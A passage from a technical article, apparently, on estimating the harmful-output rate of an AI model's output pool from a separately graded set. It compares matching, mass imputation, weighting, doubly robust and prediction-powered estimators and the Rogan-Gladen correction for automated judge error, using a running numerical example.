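$$r\propto n^{-1/d}$$

Doubling the graded set cuts this distance by 29% in 2 dimensions, but by only about 3% in 20. Halving the distance takes four times as many grades in 2 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

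Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, worked out what this does to an estimated average. Their method gives each unlabelled record the outcome of one of its *k* nearest labelled records, chosen at random. With *n* labelled and *m* unlabelled records, the error is of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

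The first term is the error from using donors that differ from their recipients, and the last two are ordinary sampling error. In one dimension, the first term shrinks faster than the sampling error. In two dimensions it shrinks at the same rate, and in three or more it eventually dominates. This fits Kim and colleagues' warning that the bias of nearest-neighbour matching is not negligible with more than one variable.

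The formula also implies that *k* = 1 is best. That may seem odd, because a single donor's grade is a noisy guide to one output. But the noise averages out over the pool, while a larger *k* brings in donors that are further away. (An evaluator who wanted the probability that one particular output is harmful should average over several donors.)

The result requires the expected outcome to change gradually with distance, and labelled records to exist wherever unlabelled ones do. It can also be too pessimistic for embeddings. The numbers in an embedding are correlated, so a thousand-number embedding may behave as if it had far fewer dimensions.

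The National Research Council warned that matching error increases with more than about five or six matching variables. A regression can handle more, because it learns which ones matter instead of looking for donors that are close on all of them. Niimi (2026), in *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion*, split Californian census records into two files that shared between 5 and 30 yes-or-no demographic variables. A logistic regression then used these to predict hidden answers about work, income and housing, with the following accuracy:

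| Training records | 5 shared variables | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| 10,000 | 80.4% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 83.4% |

Always guessing the same value scores about 80%. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 variables, and larger sets of variables needed more data. Twenty times as many records added 0.2 percentage points with 5 variables and 1.3 points with 30. Niimi's proposed Boltzmann machine, a neural network that models all the variables jointly, showed a similar pattern.

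Niimi draws no conclusion about the ideal number of variables because the last ones added described rarer characteristics, so the number and type of variables changed together. Both files also came from one survey, so the shared variables necessarily meant the same thing in each.

Yes-or-no variables cause another problem for nearest-neighbour matching, because they leave many donors equally close. Niimi's nearest-neighbour results on grocery purchases differed by up to 2.1 points between two computers that broke the ties differently.

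### Matching on a single score

An evaluator can keep many variables and still match in one dimension by combining them into a score.

One such score is the predicted grade. The evaluator fits a model on the graded set, predicts the probability of harm for every output in both files, and matches outputs whose predictions are close. Variables that predict harm strongly have a large effect on the score, and irrelevant ones have almost none.

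Meinfelder and Schaller (2020), in *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information*, compared this approach, called predictive mean matching, with random hot deck, which the EU's statistical office had used. Random hot deck divides all the shared variables into categories and picks a random donor from those in the same categories. They took German and French household records with seven shared variables, hid some values of the other variables, and filled them in with each method.

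Two variables with a true correlation of 0.87 had an average correlation of 0.57 after random hot deck and 0.83 after predictive mean matching. Raising the number of donors from 400 to 3,600 increased the average to 0.84 for predictive mean matching but did not substantially change it for random hot deck.

The categories were probably the cause. Household income, one of the shared variables, had a correlation of 0.97 with the variable being filled in, but random hot deck used it only in five broad bands. Adding donors can't restore the detail lost this way. The test was easy for predictive mean matching, though, because the study had no real consumption data. It used other measures of income instead, and household income predicts those almost perfectly.

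Earlier studies had rated random hot deck highly because its filled-in values had about the same overall distribution as the values in the donor file. That test is wrong for an evaluator who chose which outputs to grade, because a method would score well by giving the pool the graded set's harm rate, which is 21% in the running example.

The other score, known as the propensity score, is the probability that an output with given characteristics is in the graded set. The evaluator stacks the two files and fits a model that predicts which file each output is in. In the example with two topics, the score is 400/1,400 (29%) for flagged outputs about weapons and 100/2,100 (5%) for those about medicine. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain that a score like this can stand in for all the variables because, among units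 with the same score, the variables have the same distribution in both groups.

Matching on the propensity score alone can pair a recipient with a very different donor. A poem and an answer to a tax question can have the same chance of being in the graded set, so one may receive the other's grade. These mismatches cancel out over the whole pool if transportability holds, but a transferred grade is weak evidence of the individual output's quality.

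In Niimi's results, individual predictions from propensity matching were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate than predictions from each variable's average. However, Niimi had assigned records to the two files at random, so every record had the same true propensity score, which could not help to find similar records.

Niimi also points out that this measure makes methods that donate a 0 or a 1, instead of a probability, look worse than they are. If 10% of outputs are harmful, giving each output the grade of a random donor is wrong 18% of the time. Grading every output as harmless is wrong only 10% of the time, but it estimates the share of harmful outputs as zero.

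An evaluator who recorded how outputs were chosen for grading may not need to estimate the propensity score. If the choice depended only on the verdict and the language, overlap on those two variables is enough, as D'Amour and colleagues show.

### When parts of the pool have no donors

Overlap only has to hold in one direction, because the evaluator can ignore graded outputs of a kind that the pool doesn't contain.

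In practice, the graded set also needs more than a handful of each kind of output that is common in the pool. If the evaluator had graded only 20 unflagged outputs instead of 500, each would represent 4,850 outputs in the pool, and one more harmful output among the 20 would raise the estimate for the whole pool by almost 5 percentage points. Statisticians therefore often assume *strict* overlap, which sets a minimum for the probability of being in each file.

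D'Amour and colleagues show that when there are many variables, it is a strong assumption that every unit has some minimum probability of being in either file. If that minimum is 5%, no classifier can tell which file a unit came from more than 95% of the time, yet each added variable gives a classifier more information for telling the files apart. Unless the variables are strongly correlated, the assumption also requires the difference between the two files' means, averaged over the variables, to shrink towards zero as variables are added.

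An evaluator can use this as a check by training a classifier to tell the two files apart and testing it on outputs it hasn't seen. Both files should contribute equal numbers of outputs, because otherwise a classifier that always answered "pool" would be right 99% of the time.

Word counts can fail such a check completely. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried to correct judges' confidence scores on one task using labels from another, giving more weight to labelled questions that resembled the new ones. In the median case, a classifier based on words and word pairs separated the two sets of questions perfectly, and the weighting achieved nothing. The tasks were as different as mathematics and summarisation. There were also only 24 questions from one task and 16 from the other, and a classifier with so many word features can separate almost any two small sets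 of texts it was trained on.

Perfect separation is harmless if it comes from something irrelevant to the grade, such as a header that one logging system adds. The evaluator can leave the header out of *X*. Conversely, reweighting can greatly improve the balance between files without establishing overlap. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a test on census income data with 818 features, in which reweighting cut the largest difference in means from 0.558 to 0.156 standard deviations. The paper describes the remaining difference as a limitation, "not evidence of exact overlap."

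In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured how many labels it takes to cover even three variables. They wanted to estimate how often AI agents succeed at tasks, using a judge's verdicts and a separate set of human labels to correct for the judge's errors. Those errors could vary with the length of the agent's run, the type of task and how much the agent used tools. These variables had four, four and three categories, which gave 48 cells. A cell had enough labels if it had at least five successes and five failures, because the correction requires both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity.

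| Human labels | Share of target runs in cells with enough labels | Average error of the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Even with 4,800 labels, an average of 100 per cell, about a fifth of the target runs were in cells with too few labels. For those cells, the method used error rates pooled from the whole labelled set. When people instead graded a random 12% of the target runs, and the estimate used those grades to correct its predictions, the average error was only 1.8 to 2.0 points. The data were partly simulated. The paper also doesn't give the number of target runs, so the two approaches can't be compared at the same number of labels.

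Transferring grades directly is less demanding, because any graded outputs in a cell give some estimate of its rate of harm. But when harm is rare, a good estimate takes many grades. If 2% of the outputs in a cell are harmful, finding five of them takes 250 grades on average.

An evaluator with empty cells can merge them with others, or leave those outputs out and draw a conclusion about a smaller pool. Ameur and colleagues give a third option, which is to report a range:

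$$\nu\le P_B(Y=1)\le\nu+\rho$$

Here ρ is the share of the pool in cells without enough labels, and ν is what the other cells contribute to the overall rate. The lower end is the overall rate if no output in the uncovered cells is harmful, and the upper end is the rate if every output in them is.

In their worked case, the covered cells contribute 0.445 to the success rate and the uncovered cells make up 0.20 of the target. The success rate must therefore lie between 0.445, if every uncovered run failed, and 0.645, if every one succeeded. The true rate is 0.525. Extrapolating from short runs gives 0.431, which is impossible because it is below the lower bound.

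For rare harms, a small gap in coverage can matter a lot. Suppose 2% of the pool is in languages that no grader read, and 3.1% of the remainder is harmful. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 3.0% to 5.0%. If the graders had seen only flagged outputs, the range would be 1.2% to 98.2%.

Outside evidence can narrow the range. If earlier audits of the same judge showed that at most 5% of unflagged outputs are harmful, the upper end would fall from 98.2% to about 6%. But the evaluator would have to argue that the 5% figure still applies to this pool, and it might well be easier to grade a few hundred of the pool's unflagged outputs.

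## Estimating the pool's failure rate from grades given elsewhere

After choosing the shared variables, the evaluator has to estimate the pool's failure rate from the graded set. The four common methods are to copy grades from similar outputs, predict grades with a fitted model, reweight the graded set until it resembles the pool, and combine a model with weights. All four require transportability and overlap, but their other assumptions differ.

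### The running example and its margin of error

When the judge's verdict is the only shared variable, all four methods give the 3.1% failure rate calculated earlier (0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.02), not the raw rate of 21% among the graded outputs.

The uncertainty in the 3.1% comes from the 40% and the 2%, because each of those rates rests on only 500 grades. If *p*ₓ is the graded rate for outputs of kind *x* and *n*ₓ is the number of grades behind it, the standard error is

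$$\sqrt{\sum_x P_B(x)^2\,\frac{p_x(1-p_x)}{n_x}}=\sqrt{0.03^2\times\frac{0.40\times0.60}{500}+0.97^2\times\frac{0.02\times0.98}{500}}$$

or 0.61 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 4.3%.

An evaluator could easily report a standard error that is much too small. If the evaluator fills in a grade for every pool output and analyses the completed file with ordinary statistical software, the software will treat the grades as 100,000 separate human judgements, even though they were copied from only 1,000. It will then report a standard error of 0.055 points, which is eleven times too small.

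If transportability holds, the 1,000 grades are worth about as much as 815 grades of outputs drawn at random from the pool. They are worth less than 1,000 because half of them went to flagged outputs, which make up 3% of the pool and contribute about 1% of the variance. Grading 98 flagged and 902 unflagged outputs would have cut the standard error to 0.48 points, equivalent to about 1,340 random grades. (To choose that split, the evaluator would need a rough idea of the two rates beforehand.)

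None of these figures allows for a failure of transportability. If 3% of the pool's unflagged outputs are harmful, instead of the 2% that the graders found, the estimate is almost one percentage point too low. Grading more outputs from the same source would shrink the standard error but would not reduce this bias.

### Copying grades from the nearest donors

Nearest-neighbour matching is a form of what survey statisticians call hot-deck imputation. The evaluator supplies the shared variables from both files and a measure of distance. Each pool output *i* then receives the grade of the closest graded output, *d*(*i*), and the estimate is the average of the copied grades:

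$$\hat p_{NN}=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}y_{d(i)}$$

This produces a completed file with a 0 or a 1 for every pool output. Its main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't need a model of how harm depends on *X*. The method fails when the nearest donor isn't very near, which tends to happen when matching on many variables. It is also erratic when a few donors supply the grades for a large part of the pool. If one harmful output is the nearest donor for 5,000 pool outputs, it alone adds five percentage points to the estimate.

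Yang and Kim (2018), in *Integration of survey data and big observational data for finite population inference*, proved that, given transportability, overlap and some smoothness conditions, an analyst can treat the copied values as real observations, even when computing the standard error. This result does not solve the evaluator's problem, because it assumes a huge donor file that grows in proportion to the population and a much smaller survey as the recipient. The evaluator's donor file is much smaller than the pool, and each unflagged graded output is matched to 194 pool outputs on average. Treating copied grades as real would therefore give the same 0.055 points as before.

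Yang and Kim also consider averaging the grades of the *k* nearest donors. They cite simulations in which averaging over a small *k* gave a lower mean squared error than using a single donor. The error formula of Portier and colleagues favours *k* = 1, but it describes how errors shrink as files grow and doesn't determine the best *k* for a file of 1,000 grades.

### Constrained and unconstrained matching

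So far, any donor could serve any number of recipients. The National Research Council's *Constrained and Unconstrained Statistical Matching* (1991) calls this unconstrained matching. In constrained matching, every donor record must be used in proportion to its weight in the donor file. The analyst minimizes the total distance across all matches under this condition, so some recipients may get a donor that isn't their nearest.

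The constraint is meant to give the donated variable the same distribution in the matched file as in the donor file. Survey statisticians often want this because their donor file is a representative sample. Rodgers, whom the National Research Council quotes, compared unconstrained matching to drawing donors at random with replacement, which adds noise to the results.

Constrained matching would give the evaluator in the running example a badly wrong estimate. With equal weights, each graded output must donate its grade to exactly 100 pool outputs. The 500 flagged donors therefore serve 50,000 recipients, but the pool contains only 3,000 flagged outputs. The other 47,000 grades from flagged donors go to unflagged outputs, and the estimated failure rate for the pool is 21%.

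Some software uses a looser constraint. R Documentation's *NND.hotdeck* describes a matching function that lets the user limit how often each donor can serve. A limit of 100 would again force the answer to 21%, since every donor would have to serve 100 times to cover the pool. A limit of 194 would let the unflagged donors just cover the unflagged outputs and give 3.1%. With more shared variables, a limit can stop one odd donor from dominating, as long as it is loose enough to allow for the make-up of the pool.

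Rubin thought that automatic agreement with the donor file was usually a minor benefit. The National Research Council's *Choosing the Matching Variables* (1991) reports that Rubin considered it more appropriate to adjust the matched file to known population figures, where they exist. The evaluator knows the pool's exact mix of verdicts, so this advice fits the problem well.

Jauslin and Tillé (2021), in *An Efficient Approach for Statistical Matching of Survey Data*, reweight both files to have the same totals for the shared variables before doing a constrained match. With suitable weights, a flagged graded output would represent 6 pool outputs and an unflagged one 194, so the constraint would do no harm.

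However, their totals should come from the pool alone, which is not the default. When the files have no records in common, the formula blends the two files' totals according to file size, assuming that both files are samples of the same population. In the running example, the blend would raise the flagged share from 3% to about 3.5% and the estimated failure rate to 3.3%.

### Probabilities or hard grades

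A single donor supplies a hard grade, 0 or 1, while averaging several donors or fitting a model gives a probability. The choice hardly affects the estimated failure rate. Giving each pool output the grade of a random donor with the same verdict adds about 0.05 points of random error to the existing 0.61, and the total still rounds to 0.61.

The evaluator must not round the probabilities. Both 40% and 2% would round down to harmless, so the estimated failure rate would be zero.

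Hard grades are convenient if other people will use the completed file, since many programs take a single verdict per output. Jauslin and Tillé's matching step can give a recipient several donors with different weights. The analyst can average the donors' grades, or get a hard grade by picking one donor at random with probability proportional to its weight. Jauslin and Tillé balance the random picks so that the totals barely change. If the evaluator instead tossed a weighted coin for each of the 3,000 flagged outputs, the number marked harmful would typically differ from 1,200 by about 27.

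Fractional imputation avoids the random draw. *Fractional Imputation in Survey Sampling* (Yang and Kim, 2015) reviews this method, in which a record with a missing value appears several times with different values and weights. A flagged output would appear once as harmful with weight 0.4 and once as harmless with weight 0.6.

Fractional values add nothing to a probability when the grade is yes or no, but they help with severity scores. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and a 90% chance of scoring 0. Its average score is 1, so a file of averages would contain no severe outputs. Fractional values would preserve the 10% chance of a score of 10.

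### Predicting grades with a fitted model

Mass imputation replaces donors with a model, *m*(*x*), of the chance that an output with shared variables *x* is harmful. The evaluator fits the model on the graded set, usually by logistic regression for a yes-or-no grade, and averages its predictions over the pool:

$$\hat p_{MI}=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\hat m(x_i),\qquad \hat m(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^{\top}\hat\beta}}$$

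The result is a failure probability for each pool output and an overall failure rate. If some kinds of output were more likely to be selected for the pool, the evaluator calculates the overall rate as a weighted average of these probabilities.

Kim and colleagues proved that this estimate converges on the true rate if overlap and transportability hold and the model has the right form. They describe transportability as a weaker condition than ignorable selection. Selection is ignorable if, among outputs with the same *X*, the chance of being graded doesn't depend on the grade. The two conditions are the same when the grade is yes-or-no and the graded set is taken from the pool. If graders were more likely to see the harmful outputs among those with the same *X*, the failure rate in the graded set would be too high for that *X*.

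When the graded outputs come from somewhere else, such as an earlier test of the model, they were not selected from the pool, so the question of whether selection was ignorable does not apply. Outputs of the same kind may still be harmful equally often in both files. For severity scores, a valid average requires only that the mean score for each kind of output be the same in both files, whereas ignorable selection implies that the whole distribution of scores is the same.

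Kim and colleagues also argue that mass imputation reduces bias even when selection isn't ignorable. The bias of the raw average depends on how selection relates to the grades, and that of the imputed rate on how selection relates to the residuals, the part of the grades that the model fails to predict. Residuals vary less than grades, so the imputed rate should be less biased.

That is a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee, because two biases can cancel out. Suppose the pool's true rate is 3.1%, but the graders saw unusually mild examples and found 27 harmful outputs among the 500 flagged and 4 among the 500 unflagged. The raw rate would be 3.1%, correct by luck. Mass imputation would correct for the excess of flagged outputs but not for the mildness of the examples, and would give 0.9%.

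### How uncertain an imputed rate is

Estimating the model on a limited number of grades adds variance to the imputed rate. If the pool is itself a sample of a larger population, such as a month of traffic, sampling adds further variance, which shrinks as the pool grows. If the 100,000 outputs in the running example were a random sample, the sampling variance alone would give a standard error of 0.02 points, too little to change the total standard error of 0.61. With only 800 outputs, it would give 0.23 points.

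The evaluator can estimate the model's part by bootstrapping:

1. Draw 1,000 outputs from the graded set at random, with replacement.
2. Refit the model on them.
3. Predict the whole pool again and record the new failure rate.
4. Repeat many times and take the standard deviation of the recorded rates.

If the pool is a sample, each round should resample the pool as well. Kim and colleagues show that random resampling works even when the evaluator didn't choose the graded outputs at random, as long as selection is ignorable. Selection then affects which kinds of output appear in the graded set but not how often each kind is harmful.

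Their version of the method also lets an evaluator publish the repeated predictions alongside the pool, so others can calculate correct standard errors without seeing the graded outputs, which may be sensitive.

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues simulated populations of 100,000 with a single shared variable. They drew a biased sample with outcomes, taking 70% from the lower half of that variable's range and 30% from the upper half, and a separate random sample of 500 without outcomes. The table gives each method's mean squared error, scaled so that 100 is the error an ordinary average of the 500 random outcomes would have had if they had been available.

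| Method | Biased outcomes | Strong linear relation | Weak linear relation | Curved relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1,000 | 4,266 | 1,065 | 3,861 |
| Weighting | 500 | 156 | 121 | 205 |
| Weighting | 1,000 | 137 | 72 | 167 |
| Mass imputation | 500 | 105 | 108 | 128 |
| Mass imputation | 1,000 | 93 | 63 | 118 |

Mass imputation could be more accurate than using the 500 random outcomes because it used 1,000 outcomes, although these were biased. In the last column, the researchers fitted a straight line to a curved relation, which left a bias of −0.06, compared with −0.64 for the raw average, on a population mean of about 5. Weighting had a slightly smaller bias there, but its estimates varied so much more from run to run that its overall error was larger.

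The simulation was kind to both methods, though. Selection depended only on the shared variable, so transportability held by design.

### What the Pew application adds

Pew's 9,301 web-panel respondents provide a more realistic case, because nobody knows exactly how they came to be in the panels. Kim and colleagues transferred their answers to two official surveys: the Current Population Survey, with 80,075 people, and a telephone survey of health risks, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, with 441,456. They also cut the health survey down to smaller random subsets. These are the results for the share of people who took part in school groups, using only the variables that all three surveys recorded:

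| Survey receiving the answers | People | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Share of variance from that survey's own sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | 80,075 | 20.6% | 0.51 | 1% |
| Health survey, all | 441,456 | 20.0% | 0.51 | 2% |
| Health survey, subset | 80,000 | 20.0% | 0.52 | 8% |
| Health survey, subset | 8,000 | 20.3% | 0.69 | 45% |
| Health survey, subset | 800 | 21.0% | 1.54 | 86% |

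Going from 80,000 people to 441,456 barely made the estimate more precise, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from Pew's 9,301 answers. An evaluator with a pool of millions can therefore run an expensive judge on just a random sample of it. Once that sample is large, only more human grades will make the estimate noticeably more precise.

The choice of variables affected the estimate far more than the size of the survey did. Adding income and volunteering, as in the previous section, lowered the estimate to 13.4%, a drop of about 14 standard errors. Using all the variables that the health survey shared with Pew's, which didn't include volunteering, gave 19.8%. Each of these estimates had a standard error of about half a point or less, which didn't show that changing the variables could move the estimate by six or seven points.

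Weighting with the same variables gave 13.6% and 19.3%. The close agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that either is right. Both assume that the chosen variables account for how the Pew respondents differ from everyone else, so leaving out an important variable can bias both in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also point out that an imputed answer reflects how people were asked in the original survey, here through a web panel. Transferred grades likewise reflect the original graders' instructions and habits, so the 3.1% estimates the share of pool outputs that those graders would have called harmful.

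### Weighting the graded set to resemble the pool

Instead of filling in the pool, the evaluator can leave it ungraded and change how much each graded output counts. The weight of a graded output is the odds that an output of its kind belongs to the pool instead of the graded set:

$$\hat p_W=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}w_jy_j}{\sum_{j\in A}w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{P(\text{in }B\mid x_j)}{P(\text{in }A\mid x_j)}$$

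In the running example, the weights are 3,000/500 = 6 for flagged outputs and 97,000/500 = 194 for unflagged ones. The 200 harmful flagged outputs therefore represent 1,200 in the pool, and the 10 harmful unflagged ones represent 1,940. The estimated total is 3,140 harmful outputs out of 100,000, or 3.1% again.

The method gives each graded output a weight but does not grade individual pool outputs. The same weights work for every question the graders answered, such as whether an output was harmful, accurate or polite, whereas mass imputation needs a new model for each question.

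A common mistake is to stack the two files, estimate each output's chance of being in the graded set, and weight by one over that chance. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) shows that this gives biased results. The weights make the graded set resemble the two files combined rather than the pool. The estimated chance is still fine for finding similar outputs, which is how the previous section used it.

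With a pool of 100,000, the mistake is small, because the combined rate is 3.3%. But if the evaluator has only a random sample of 1,000 pool outputs, 30 of them flagged, the stacked file has 530 flagged outputs and 1,470 unflagged, and the estimate rises to 12.1%. Using the odds still weights flagged and unflagged outputs in the ratio of 6 to 194, which gives an estimate of 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by counting each sampled record a number of times equal to its survey weight. Each of the 1,000 sampled outputs would count as 100, which restores the pool's true size before the evaluator estimates any output's chance of selection.

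Weighting fails if the model of selection is wrong. It is also unstable when some kinds of output had very little chance of being graded, because a few grades then receive very large weights.

### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions for the pool and corrects them using the model's errors on the graded set, weighted to resemble the pool:

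$$\hat p_{DR}=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\hat m(x_i)+\frac{\sum_{j\in A}w_j\{y_j-\hat m(x_j)\}}{\sum_{j\in A}w_j}$$

A doubly robust estimator converges on the pool's true failure rate if either the model of the grades or the model of selection is right, even if the evaluator doesn't know which.

In the previous section's example of flagged outputs about weapons and medicine, the correct estimate was 850 harmful outputs in the pool.

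Suppose the model of the grades ignores topic and predicts a 40% chance of harm for each of the pool's 3,000 outputs, or 1,200 harmful outputs in total. On the 400 graded weapons outputs, it predicts 160 harmful ones, 20 fewer than the graders found. Each graded weapons output stands for 2.5 in the pool, so the correction is +50. On the 100 graded medicine outputs, it predicts 40 harmful ones, 20 more than the graders found. Each graded medicine output stands for 20 in the pool, so the correction is −400. The corrected estimate is 1,200 + 50 − 400 = 850 harmful outputs.

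Suppose instead that the weights ignore topic, but the model correctly predicts 45% for weapons and 20% for medicine. The predictions add up to 850. The model's errors cancel within each topic, so they still sum to zero after the wrong weights are applied, and the estimate stays at 850. If both the model and the weights ignore topic, the estimate is 1,200.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations of 20,000, with 500 outcomes from a biased sample and a reference sample of about 1,000. They made a model wrong by leaving out one of the four variables that determined both the outcome and selection. Weighting failed when the selection model was wrong, and prediction failed when the outcome model was wrong. The doubly robust estimate did well in both cases and when both models were right.

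They didn't try leaving the variable out of *both* models. This case is more worrying for an evaluator, because a variable missing from the files is missing from both the model and the weights. Double robustness protects against using the available variables badly in one of the two models, but not against a failure of transportability.

In the simulations, the simplest standard error formula gave intervals that were too narrow when the selection model was wrong. A formula designed to allow for either model being wrong did better.

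Combining the two methods is especially useful with flexible machine-learning models. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) explains that if an analyst simply averages such a model's predictions, the error may not halve with each fourfold increase in data, as it usually would. In the doubly robust estimate, the remaining bias depends on the *product* of the two models' errors. If the predicted rates are all 10% too low and the weights, before any rescaling, are 10% too low for every kind of output, the bias is only about 1% of the true rate.

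The evaluator shouldn't measure a flexible model's errors on the outputs it was trained on. A model that has nearly memorised its training grades will appear to make almost no errors, so the correction will be close to zero even if its predictions for the pool are poor. To avoid this, the evaluator can use cross-fitting, which splits the graded set into, say, five parts and predicts the grades in each part with models trained on the other four. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) provides theory for this approach when one file is a random sample and the other isn't.

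### Prediction-powered inference when the files differ

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with a machine's predictions for many unlabelled records. Its basic form assumes that *X* has the same distribution in both files, as it would if the graded outputs were a random draw from the pool. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends it to files with different distributions.

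They first separate three questions that have the same answer only when the distributions match. In their example, a social media company labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. The company might want to know the share of problematic comments among those it labelled, among those it didn't, or on the whole platform. In the running example, the corresponding figures are 21%, 3.1% and 3.3%.

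For the unlabelled records, their estimate starts from the weighted average of the human grades and adds a correction based on a prediction *f*, such as a judge's score:

$$\hat p_{PP}=\hat p_W+\hat\omega\left(\bar f_B-\bar f_{A,w}\right)$$

Here f̄_B is the average prediction in the pool and f̄_{A,w} is the weighted average prediction in the graded set. The paper calculates the pool average slightly differently, using weighted records from both files. If the weighted graded set happens to have a higher average prediction than the pool, the correction lowers the estimate. The analyst chooses ω from the data to minimize the variance. With ω = 1, the formula is the doubly robust one with *f* in place of the fitted model.

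The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. If *f* is useless, ω goes to about zero and the estimate is close to the weighted average. In large samples, the result is never less precise than weighting alone, though it is usually less precise than the best possible doubly robust estimate, which requires a good model of the grades.

In the running example, using the judge's verdict as *f* would not improve the estimate, because the weights already make the flagged share equal in both files. A finer score could help. Suppose the judge also rates each output from 0 to 100, and this rating explains 30% of the variation in grades among outputs with the same verdict. The standard error would fall from 0.61 points to about 0.51, the same reduction that about 430 more grades would give.

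Zou and colleagues used simulated data sets of 50,000 records to test the method for the two files combined. The prediction-powered standard errors were never larger than those from weighting alone, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But each record had at least a 20% chance of having a label, and the researchers knew that chance exactly. In the running example, only about 0.5% of the unflagged outputs in the two files have a grade.

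Knowing the selection chances matters because a good prediction can't generally make up for wrong weights in this method. Zou and colleagues let the analyst estimate the chances, but the selection model must then be correct. A doubly robust version is safer for an evaluator who kept no record of how outputs reached the graders. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes one by Testa and colleagues that works with estimated chances and needs only the selection model or the prediction model to be correct, though it still requires transportability.

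## Using automated judges' verdicts as shared variables

An automated judge can give a verdict on every output in both files. The verdict is usually the most useful single shared variable because, unlike language or length, it is an attempt to answer the same question the human graders answered.

Like any rubric item, the verdict has to come from the same model and instructions in both files, because even small changes in wording can affect it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports results from one judge model that graded the answers of six models under twelve prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from prompts that differed only in surface wording. So if the graded set comes with verdicts from an unknown prompt, the evaluator should discard them and run the judge again.

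### What stays the same between the files

The previous section applied the graded set's harm rates (40% for flagged outputs and 2% for unflagged ones) to the pool to estimate its failure rate. This assumes transportability, meaning that among outputs with the same verdict, the same share is harmful in both files. Much of the work on judges instead assumes *stable error rates*, meaning that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both files.

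The two assumptions sound like two ways of putting the same thing, but they usually can't both be true. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm in either file as

$$\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid\text{flag})}{P(Y=0\mid\text{flag})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid Y=0)}{P(\text{flag}\mid Y=1)}$$

Transportability makes the first fraction on the right the same in both files, and stable error rates do the same for the second. Unless the judge is perfect, the two assumptions together imply that the overall harm rate is also the same in both files, in which case the evaluator could have used the raw rate. When the harm rates differ, the evaluator therefore has to choose between the two assumptions.

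### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The standard method for an evaluator who assumes stable error rates comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true harm rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *t* its specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the harmful outputs and a share 1 − *t* of the harmless ones, so the total share that it flags is

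$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-t)$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. (From here on, *J* stands for this index and not for a judge's verdict.)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the estimator to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity comes from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If a second had tested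 positive, the estimate would have been below zero.

A negative estimate means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of positive tests, whatever the true prevalence. Edwards and colleagues point out that this can happen when the validation data don't apply to the people in the main study.

### When verdicts decide what gets graded

The running example shows how badly this can go wrong. The graders found 210 harmful outputs, of which the judge had flagged 200, and 790 harmless ones, of which it had left 490 unflagged. The sensitivity therefore seems to be 200/210 = 0.952 and the specificity 490/790 = 0.620. The judge flagged 3% of the pool, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

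$$\frac{0.03+0.620-1}{0.952+0.620-1}\approx-0.61$$

or a failure rate of −61%. A judge with a specificity of 0.620 would flag 38% of harmless outputs, and no pool could then have a flagged share of only 3%.

Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that checks only the positive tests against the truth will overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. The graders in the running example also checked some unflagged outputs, but a far smaller share of them than of the flagged ones. Selecting outputs this way is often sensible. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same half-and-half design for algorithms that search medical records for a disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, 500 random records will contain only about ten cases, too few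 to measure sensitivity well.

The remedy, which Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests, amounts to weighting the graded outputs back to the pool's mix of verdicts before calculating the error rates. Each flagged output counts 6 times and each unflagged one 194 times:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as graded | 200 | 10 | 95.2% |
| Harmful, weighted to the pool | 1,200 | 1,940 | 38.2% |
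| Harmless, as graded | 300 | 490 | 38.0% |
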